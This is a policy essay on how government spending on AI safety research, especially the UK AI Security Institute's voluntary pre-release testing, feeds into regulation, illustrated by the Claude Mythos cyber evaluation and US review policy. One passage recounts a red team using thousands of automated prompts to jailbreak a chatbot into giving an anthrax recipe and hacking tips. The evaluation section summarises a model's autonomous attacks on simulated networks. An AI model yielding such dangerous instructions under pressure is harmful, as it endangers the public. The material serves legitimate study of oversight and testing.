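# How National Spending on AI Safety Research Shapes Regulation and Standards

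## From a research budget to a rule: the steps and how to test for influence

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, probe the safeguards companies build around them, and look for ways to keep AI systems under human control. AI companies do much of this work. In recent years governments have begun to fund it too, partly to understand how AI may develop and partly in the hope of influencing AI rules at home and abroad.

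That hope is hardest to fulfil for a state with neither a large market nor a leading AI company. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are American or Chinese, and the broadest AI law so far is European. Even Britain, where Google's DeepMind laboratory began, is in a weak position. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that it lacks the United States' direct leverage over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A smaller state has even less leverage. It can still hire good researchers, but it is an open question whether their findings change the rules that others write.

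### The steps between money and a rule

Six steps lead from a national research budget to a clause in a rule, and a programme can stall at any of them.

1. Money. A government commits funds, preferably for several years, since few specialists will leave a good job for a one-year programme.
2. Staff and computing. The new body has to recruit people whom AI companies would also like to hire, and it needs enough processing power to run large models and experiments on them.
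3. Access to models. Anyone can study a model whose developer has published its parameters. For the rest, a tester depends on the developer, above all for pre-deployment testing, which means examination by an outside body before the public release.
4. Usable findings. A result helps a drafter only if it comes in a form that fits a rule: a test procedure, a threshold, a definition, a list of safeguards that work.
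5. Uptake. Somebody who writes, applies or enforces a rule uses the finding.
6. A rule that survives politics. Legislators can water a text down, delay it or repeal it, and a new government can drop it.

Real cases are messier than the list. A regulator may commission the research itself, in which case its use of the findings is partly settled before the funding starts, and a body that has produced useful findings once will get access more easily the next time. Still, the order of the steps is a fair guide to where things go wrong, and the losses compound. If each of the five transitions between steps succeeded four times in five (an invented and probably generous figure), only about a third of the programmes would end in a lasting rule.

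Any influence research has on a rule can still be lost if the rule is revoked, as the United States shows. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 put considerable emphasis on reporting safety tests to the government. Mok recounts in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

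Governments usually give the middle of this sequence, from hiring to findings, to an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain founded one in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike a regulator, such an institute usually has no power to compel a company to do anything, including hand over a model, hold back a release or pay a fine. It can affect rules only through other people's use of its work.

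### Laws, codes and technical standards

The rule at the end of the sequence can be a law, a code of practice or a technical standard, and who writes it depends on which of these it is. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a legislature has to pass it. A code of practice is more detailed, and companies can choose whether to sign it. They often do so because signing is the easiest way to show that they comply with a law. A technical standard is more detailed still. Specialists on a standards body's committees agree on how to carry out a test, secure a system or document it, and their text becomes compulsory only if a law or a contract requires it. EU law also has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard. The European Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply.

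The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on all three. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) outlines the Act. It bans a short list of uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on the field of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. These systems take up 44 of the 113 articles. Their providers must run a risk-management process and largely certify their own compliance. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added a part on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must publish and keep technical documentation on these models. For models with "systemic risk", a class that for now begins at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of computing, they must also test the model, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents.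 National authorities supervise the high-risk systems, while the AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their annual turnover for breaching their duties.

The EU AI Act obliges the provider of a powerful model to test it, but leaves open which tests count and what result is good enough. For high-risk systems, the Commission looks to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to fill such gaps. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for codes of practice, which the AI Office draws up with public agencies, civil society groups, academics and AI companies. A state outside the EU has no vote on the Act, though its companies must follow the rules when they sell into Europe. But a wider group of people later works out the practical details, where technical knowledge counts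 most. Crum expects both processes to draw on work from outside the EU, because the companies and experts who help write the codes also operate elsewhere and the standards bodies belong to global networks.

### Where regulatory power comes from

Whether a small state can use such openings depends on what gives a jurisdiction influence over rules beyond its borders. The best-known answer starts with market size. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes a "Brussels effect", by which EU rules become global ones without any treaty or threat. In Bradford's account, the jurisdiction needs a large domestic market, considerable regulatory capacity and a readiness to enforce strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards for different markets,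 a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Where all of these conditions hold, a company adjusts its whole production to the rules of the strictest large market, which is the de facto form of the effect. Exporters that have paid for the change then have a motive to lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that domestic competitors bear the cost too. If the lobbying works, the rule spreads through legislation, which is the de jure form. The standard digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which large technology companies applied well beyond Europe and which influenced legislation in California and Brazil. Bradford regards most of this influence as a by-product of building the single market, which complicates the case for spending money to get the same result deliberately.

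The political scientists Bach and Newman (2005) had argued earlier, in *Even Giants Need a Club*, that a big market gives a state only latent power, and that the state needs institutions to use it. They define regulatory capacity as the ability of a state or union to write rules for its own market, check whether companies follow them and punish those that do not. As evidence, they compare two fields over three decades. The United States long dominated the international regulation of securities, with Europe gaining ground only later, while Europe did far better at exporting its model for personal data. If market size alone determined influence, the two should have had similar success in both fields. In a later article, Bach and Newman (2007) attribute Europe's growing influence in global markets to the rise of a regulatory state within Europe.

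The two accounts overlap, since Bradford lists regulatory capacity among her own conditions. The capacity account also offers little to a small country, because Bach and Newman claim that capacity raises the chance of influence *given a large market*. They compare two very large markets, so they cannot show what expertise achieves without one. Their point about timing is more useful here. A state relies on capacity it built earlier, usually for other purposes, and its existing institutions limit what it can improvise when a new demand arrives. A government that starts hiring testers once a foreign rule is in draft has probably started too late.

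One historical case in their survey of earlier work is closer to the position of a small expert state. After the Second World War, aircraft had to land often to refuel, so the spread of the British Empire gave British negotiators an edge over the Americans in talks on civil aviation. Better technology then made those possessions less valuable, and the larger American share of the market gave the Americans more influence. Expertise in testing AI models could give a small state a similar edge if others need it and cannot easily get it elsewhere, but it would lose its value once the big players had their own testers.

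Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right model for the AI Act. He proposes "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several independent jurisdictions face a common problem, none of them knows the best answer, and each watches the others and copies selectively. He argues that AI's risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital services, that companies want some regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and that a provider can fairly easily offer different AI applications in different countries, so Bradford's non-divisibility condition fails. He also argues that the Act is so open-ended that other countries would have trouble copying it and the EU itself will probably revise it in light of experience abroad. Mok, in an opinion chapter for a European liberal think tank, has similar doubts because many countries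 now want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and because European governments disagree on how much regulation is wise.

Crum's argument is a forecast based on features of the market and the law, made in August 2025, when it was too early to measure the Act's effect abroad. It also seems stronger for applications than for the models underneath them. A company can easily make a European version of a hiring tool. A frontier model is expensive to train, few companies can do it, and a safety test before release covers the same model wherever the company sells it. Bradford's mechanism may still work for that narrow group of products. Young argues more generally, in *The European Union as a Global Regulator?*, that the EU's regulatory influence varies systematically. A single law could therefore have strong influence in one part and hardly any in another.

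The accounts lead to different expectations for a small, expert state. If influence depends on market size, the state's research gives it no leverage over foreign companies, and its ideas can have a wide effect only if a large market adopts them in its rules. If capacity matters as well, the state can offer testing expertise to jurisdictions that have buyers but lack testers. There seems to be demand for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. (A Beijing safety institute co-led the work, and the report warns against reading it as a ranking.) If Crum is right, a good method can spread on its merits from anywhere, and a small state has its best chance where regulators are least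 sure of themselves. But jurisdictions would then borrow from one another in all directions, making it much harder to tell who influenced whom.

### A test for influence

Regulatory influence is a change in the content, timing or enforcement of a rule that would not have happened without the influencing state's action. It is hard to show that the change would not have happened otherwise, because nobody can rerun the drafting of a law with the research programme removed. A claim of influence therefore needs three kinds of support.

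A claim that research influenced a rule needs three kinds of support. The first is a documentary trace, such as a citation, meeting minutes, a consultation response or, best of all, two successive drafts that differ in the relevant place after the finding became available. The second is a plausible channel through which the finding could have reached the drafters in time, usually test results, an expert on the drafting group, a technical standard or advice to a legislature. The third is a judgement of what would have happened without the research, based on whether the text was already moving in that direction, whether somebody else had offered the same idea, and whether comparable jurisdictions that never saw the research ended up with the same rule.

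A citation alone meets only the first of these demands, because drafters cite research that supports what they had already decided as well as research that changed their minds, and the footnote looks the same in both cases. Resemblance is even weaker evidence, because two governments that face the same problem and read the same literature will often write similar things. For example, Crum mentions that the statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 echoes many concerns of the AI Act without naming the Act as an important source. This may reflect European influence, but delegates from dozens of countries may equally have been worried about the same things.

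The judgement about the alternative will seldom be certain, so most verdicts will have to describe influence as well supported, likely or merely possible. The test is also biased towards documented influence. A research programme that slowly changed how officials think about a risk would score poorly, even if its eventual effect was large.

### How often research changes policy

No experiment has measured how often safety research changes AI rules. But economists have measured how often governments act on research in other fields, and two studies are careful enough to give a rough idea of the rate.

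*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, guessed the effect of a programme for young children and could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a trial abroad had found. They paid the equivalent of about $36 on average and moved their estimates towards the result, although roughly a quarter did not change theirs. Large studies influenced them more than small ones, but it made no difference whether a study came from the United States or a developing country. This is mildly encouraging for a state that hopes foreigners will read its research, though the experiment included no Brazilian study for comparison.

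The other experiment tested whether research findings changed policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers randomly divided 1,818 municipalities and invited the mayors of 881 to a 45-minute session, where an instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters induce people to pay their taxes. The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a municipality belonged to phoned officials and asked whether it sent such reminders. Since keen mayors were more likely to attend, the researchers used the random invitation to isolate the effect of attending. Attendance raised adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% interval runs from about zero to just over 20 points, so the true effect could be sizeable or close to zero. The average gain across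 all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was roughly four points.

In the control group, which received no invitation, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders anyway. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like that group, about 42% of them ended up with the policy, and three-quarters of those would have had it without the session. An observer who credited the session whenever a mayor attended and the letters later went out would therefore have been wrong three times out of four, despite having a trace, a mechanism and a perfect resemblance.

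Hjort and colleagues caution that reminder letters are cheap, easy and politically harmless, and that the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. They also acknowledge that the session may have worked partly because mayors learned that such letters exist, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined whether governments use research they have asked for themselves. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that helps public bodies test small changes to their letters and emails. City staff had helped design each trial and had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand. The researchers spent a year contacting every department involved to find out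 what it had sent since its trial. The cities had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

Strong results made surprisingly little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the innovations with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those with a negative one. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. Adoption depended much more on whether the city was already sending the letter before the trial. When the trial only changed the wording of an existing letter, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When the trial introduced a new letter, the city kept it in 6 of 52 (12%). Experts surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. The gap persisted in comparisons within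 the same city, and the most likely explanation is inertia, since rewording a routine letter takes very little effort, while someone has to take responsibility for sending a new one. When asked what would have helped, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

Their coding method is also worth using here. For each trial, they compared the city's old letter, the version under test and the letter now in use, and counted an adoption only when the tested features had carried over into the current letter. The nearest equivalent for an AI rule is to compare the draft from before a finding, the finding itself and the final text. This traces influence much better than a citation does, though it doesn't show whether the drafters would have made the change anyway.

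Neither 10 points nor 27% is a forecast for AI, where three differences suggest lower uptake. A mayor can order a reminder letter, but an AI law needs the approval of a parliament and, in the EU, of the member states as well. Reminder letters have no organised opponents, while a duty to test frontier models falls on some of the richest companies in the world, which may oppose it. The Brazilian and American officials were also deciding their own policies, whereas a small state wants to influence the policies of others. However, AI regulators know that they lack technical knowledge, so they may listen more closely to researchers than a city finance department does.

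The finding about existing letters probably carries over best to AI, because such inertia is common in large organisations. DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed Hjort and colleagues' data and found a similar pattern. The session persuaded municipalities more if they already sent some form of reminder, though another model could also explain this. This suggests that a finding has a better chance of being adopted when it can be added to a text that somebody is already drafting, such as a code with an empty section on testing or a standard in committee, than when it requires a rule that nobody has started to write. It also suggests that a government misallocates its budget if it spends everything on strengthening the evidence and nothing on placing people where these texts are drafted.

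## The UK's AI Security Institute: buying the ability to test foreign companies' models

Britain's main investment in AI safety is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models built mostly in the United States and shares its findings with ministers, security agencies and the developers. Mint describes it as the world's best-funded agency of its kind, so if research money alone can change AI rules, the effect should be easiest to see here.

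### The money, 2023 to 2026

The UK government began in 2023 by giving £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI models. That year Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, he announced the permanent institute that took over the taskforce's work.

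The next large commitment came in the 2025 Spending Review, when Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The London Weekly's *£55 billion research boost to power Britain's next wave of breakthroughs* lists the same sum among the allocations that the science department, DSIT, confirmed that October. DSIT's research budget runs from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (2025). If the £240 million covers those four years, it comes to £60 million a year. The institute's website lists its funding as £66 million per financial year, which is close enough to suggest that both figures describe largely the same money.

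The two commitments make £340 million, while the New York Times article puts total government backing at £360 million and gives no breakdown. The article appeared before the October 2026 Budget, so its total is unlikely to be the £240 million plus the Budget's £120 million. Rounding or a smaller top-up could explain the £20 million difference. It is also unclear which pot the money for 2025/26, the year before the new allocation began, came from.

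The extra £120 million followed months of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security breaches during testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced the money on 24 October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that John Healey, the new chancellor, included it in the Budget. If all of it is new, the total since 2023 is about £480 million. The announcement did not specify a period, but if spread evenly over the three full financial years left in the current allocation, the money would add £40 million a year, or about 60% of the present budget.

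The stated purpose of the new money matters as much as the amount. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes developing technical standards alongside testing and research. Standards lead to rules more directly than test reports do, because companies may later have to follow them. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the increase, which the trade association had requested in its own Budget submission, and called the institute a real source of expertise and influence. techUK is an interested party, since it represents an industry that benefits from public testing without having to submit to it.

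The American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, according to both Mint and The Indian Express. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. The ratio is a poor guide to their relative influence. CAISI can draw on the expertise of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the established federal agency it is part of. The US government also has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, so it could require by law the cooperation that Britain has to attract with money and skill.

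### Staff, computing, software and grants

The institute mainly needed people who could have worked for the companies it tests. It now has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. Technical staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is generous for the civil service, but The Indian Express reports that many of them gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. The government could not match those packages, so it relied on flexible pay, interesting access and a sense of public duty to recruit them. After three years, it is hard to tell whether this will keep people for longer than a "tour of duty", as some staff call it.

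The institute's leaders come from AI companies, academia and government. Chief technology officer Jade Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took charge in 2025. Shortly before, Leung had also become the prime minister's AI adviser. Her second job probably did more for the institute's access to policymaking than another round of experiments would have, because the prime minister now had an adviser who knew the test results, but it also made that access depend on one appointment.

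The institute's priority access to national computing facilities is a large subsidy in kind that its budget figures leave out. The government is spending more than £1.5 billion on these facilities, which the institute shares with other researchers and could not build on £66 million a year.

Some of the institute's money went into Inspect, a software framework for building and running tests of AI models, which it released as open source in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question or a long session in which the model uses tools and runs commands inside an isolated computer. Inspect runs the test on whichever model the tester chooses and logs every step. Others can repeat the test on a different model or use the log to check whether the model or the set-up caused a failure. Two laboratories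 that use the same tasks and settings can therefore compare their results, which is difficult when each has written its own code.

The institute also pays for outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The larger Alignment Project has £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It has backed 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most £450,000 each. These grants build up a research field, and some of the researchers may later advise their own governments. The research will take a long time to lead to rules, though, because alignment is an unsolved scientific problem and regulators can't yet write a reliable method for it into a standard.

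### How testing by consent works

A test begins when the company agrees to provide access. The institute then attacks the model, and the company receives the results and decides what to fix. Testing can happen before release, after it, or both, depending on the arrangement.

The arrangement with Anthropic covered more than finished models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees and internal security information. They could also work with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings, which is much harder to do after a launch, when users may already be able to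 exploit any weakness.

Reporters from the New York Times watched the institute's "red team", which simulates attacks, try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The model refused at first. The team then used an algorithm to bombard it with thousands of automated questions and prompts until the model produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It shares such results with the developer, which repairs the weakness and reports back.

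A company gets a free and unusually skilled team to attack its model, including people from the intelligence services with knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that is hard to find elsewhere. It can also point to a government test when customers or politicians ask whether its model is safe. The government learns what is coming before the public does and builds up expertise that a later regulator could use, but it doesn't get a full view of the model. The institute describes its access to the companies' development approaches as privileged, while The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both can be true only if the privileged access is fairly narrow.

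The institute also shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is sensible for information such as how to make anthrax, and companies would be unlikely to give access to a tester who published everything. But it means that some of the institute's influence, if it exists, will never leave a documentary trace.

The institute belonged to DSIT for most of its existence. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, promised that the institute's new name would not change its work, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank,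 objected that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up and that another reorganisation would make it lose focus. The move has an advantage for the institute, because the Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. It also puts the testers in the same department as the officials who promote AI adoption.

### One evaluation: Claude Mythos Preview

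The clearest example of what this spending buys comes from April 2026. Anthropic had been using early versions of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally since 24 February and had found it alarmingly good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. When it announced the model on 7 April, it limited access to defensive work by selected partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software.

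According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, outside testers received a snapshot of the model before its release and could run open-ended tests of its cyber abilities at their own discretion. Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment. The system card mentions "government organizations" without naming them, but the Indian Express reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access.

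The institute was probably the source of one set of anonymous test results in the system card, which closely resembles its own. In both accounts, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, failed in a second simulation, of industrial equipment, and kept improving up to the limit on computing. The system card estimates that the network attack would take a human expert "over 10 hours", which is consistent with the institute's estimate of 20.

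The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. On the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. These tasks measure single skills, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines.

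The institute had therefore built a "cyber range", a practice network for longer attacks, called "The Last Ones". It takes 32 steps to get from a first look around the network to full control. The testers gave each model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success.

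A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so its failure to complete the range is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. The testers noted that their ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

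The institute published all of this six days after Anthropic's announcement. It could hardly have done so that quickly without access before the launch. Speed mattered because governments had to respond when the company's own claims were almost the only other evidence. The results were soon out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of the model later completed all of the institute's cyber simulations.

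The evaluation did not cause the restricted release, which Anthropic attributes to its own tests. The British results supported what the company had already said publicly about its model, so the case is a weak test of the institute's independence. A finding that a company would have preferred to keep quiet would be a stronger test.

### Who used the findings

British ministers were the first to use the institute's findings. Two days after publication, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and sign up for official warnings. They admitted that they recommended the same measures against conventional attacks. The research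 thus gave the ministers a reason to write, but they drew their advice from existing schemes. American cities in the adoption study by DellaVigna and colleagues similarly accepted changes much more readily when they could attach them to something they were already sending.

Ofcom, which supervises communications networks, followed on 21 April with a letter to the operators of essential services. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited and linked to the evaluation, told the operators to assess the risk from frontier models in line with their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would contact them to check on progress. The operators' duties did not change, but a supervisor was using the finding to apply a rule, which is uptake in the full sense. The letter may also have affected the timing of enforcement.

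The findings lost some precision in the letters. The ministers wrote that the model was "substantially" more capable, while Black wrote "incrementally". Neither letter mentioned the caveat about undefended networks. The ministers also wrote that frontier capabilities in general were doubling every four months, but The Decoder gives the institute's February estimate as 4.7 months, and for cyber capabilities only. The Record reported the limitations alongside the letter, as well as a warning from the security technologist Bruce Schneier that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat.

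In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three bodies may well have known the institute's results, but the statement doesn't mention the institute or visibly draw on its results, and it explicitly introduces no new expectations. It therefore counts as resemblance.

The best evidence of use abroad comes from Australia. APRA, the country's banking regulator, cited the institute's testing as confirmation of what Mythos could do autonomously, in support of a letter that called for a "step-change" in cyber practices. This influence is easy to trace because the test results were public. But APRA had already completed a review that found weaknesses in how financial firms managed AI, and it described Mythos as making an existing message more urgent. A bulletin from the BIS in Basel, through which central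 banks cooperate, also charts the performance of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the institute's test "The Last Ones". Central bankers were therefore using a British test to understand the problem, though publishing a chart is well short of making a rule.

Singapore's financial regulator warned banks about the new models on 17 April, four days after the institute published its evaluation. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats Implications for Financial Institutions* (2026), a consultancy's summary, attributes the warning to the launch of Mythos and of a cyber model from OpenAI, and does not mention British tests. If that is right, a capable regulator reached much the same conclusion from the companies' announcements. In that case, Ofcom and APRA would probably have written something similar without the institute, perhaps a little later and with less confidence. Their use of the evaluation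 is well documented, but it is no more than possible that the evaluation changed the content of any rule.

### Copies and lookalikes abroad

A testing method can last longer than a test result, which is soon out of date. If other governments tested models with Inspect, they would adopt some British decisions about how to run a test and what to record. The institute states a more modest aim, which is to let the wider research community use such tools and build on them. Free software is easy to adopt, and a download doesn't show that an official relied on the result. A foreign government's test report that named Inspect would show influence on how that government measures AI. To show influence on how it regulates AI, a rule or an enforcement decision would have to rest on that report. Without that evidence, regulatory influence through Inspect is possible but unproven.

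More countries have copied the institute itself, or at least built something like it. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have similar bodies. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told the New York Times that the British one had become a template. She had helped to organise a visit by Leung to meet Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that in May 2026 the two countries agreed to share information and research, work on best practice in testing and make staff exchanges possible. The timing of the visit and Shen's account make it likely that the British institute influenced the creation of Australia's, although Shen has a stake in the visit's success. For most of the other countries, the shared interest after Bletchley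 is enough to explain why they have similar bodies.

The New York Times article makes a bolder claim about the United States. It describes the institute's work as "becoming a blueprint" for other governments and says President Trump's officials are weighing a vetting scheme for AI models with "some similarities" to what Britain does. If Britain had changed the plans of the country where most leading developers are based, this would be by far the largest return on its spending.

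In 2025 the British and American governments promised to deepen the partnership between AISI and CAISI, including joint work on measurement and standards and an exchange of staff. British methods could have reached American officials that way. But the article cites no American document or official that credits AISI, and no draft that changed after contact with it.

The Americans also had precedents. They announced an institute in the same week of November 2023 as Britain, and in August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden's 2023 order had already covered the reporting of safety tests. After Mythos, any administration worried about cyber-attacks might have thought of examining such models before release, as governments do with new medicines. The similarity justifies looking for borrowing, but on this evidence British influence on the American plans is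 only a possibility.

### Dependence on the companies

An institute that can test models only with companies' consent can lose access to them at any time. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as saying that a body which relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Besides the immediate risk that a company will withhold a model, testers may soften their findings to keep access to the next one. Neither the public nor a foreign regulator could easily detect this, because much of the work stays private.

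The institute has other ties to the companies it tests. Staff move from the companies to the institute and may want to move back. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, which dealt with one conflict of interest at considerable personal cost. In the Budget that gave the institute £120 million, the government also announced a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government funds the institute while accepting a large gift from two of the companies it tests.

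Defenders of the arrangement answer that companies cooperate because the testing is good, and that compulsion might get worse cooperation. The record gives them some support. The institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and companies continued to give it models. Anthropic supplied sensitive material that a statute might not have covered and improved its defences as a result. The case of Mythos is particularly awkward for those who put their faith in legal powers. The EU had passed the broadest AI law in the world, yet The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes a Europe without access to the model, while Britain, with no such law, had tested it before release. (Mythos was not on general sale, so this was not a full trial of the EU's powers.)

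Technical usefulness therefore explains how the institute gained access to companies' models. It gives a company a reason to cooperate unless something more important prevents it, and a small state with a good laboratory could hope to offer the same. But it does not protect that access from decisions made elsewhere. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and when the institute resumed testing the newest models in October, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the American government had been the obstacle.

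## The United States asks to test first: how a rival regulator can limit access

Until 2026, developers alone decided whether AISI could test their models before release. That year the American government began to influence the decision too. It set up its own review of frontier models, much of it secret, and in September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had examined them.

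### How the American review took shape

The first step resembled the British arrangement. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow evaluations before and after a model's release, and CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

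The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the White House was already considering a stronger measure, an executive order on government review of new models, after a year of deregulation. It attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using. If an American company's model prompted the new policy, British testing can at most have influenced its form.

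A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed the order on 2 June with a 30-day limit.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order does not authorise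 a compulsory licence, and *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as ending with the public release. The American government gets access before everyone else. If a company then releases the model to its partners and the public on the same day, a foreign tester that has to wait for the American review to finish has no time to test it before release. The order does not specify whether a foreign government's institute can be a trusted partner.

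The order also shifted responsibility within the federal government. CAISI had become the government's main tester, but the order doesn't mention it, and the agencies in charge only have to consult its parent department. CAISI was AISI's formal partner in the United States, so Britain had invested in a relationship with an office that no longer led the work.

A week later CAISI's public role shrank as well. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. The pause itself is now well established, though the claim that officials ordered it still rests on the unnamed sources. Members of Congress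 asked about the pause in August, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* stated as a fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

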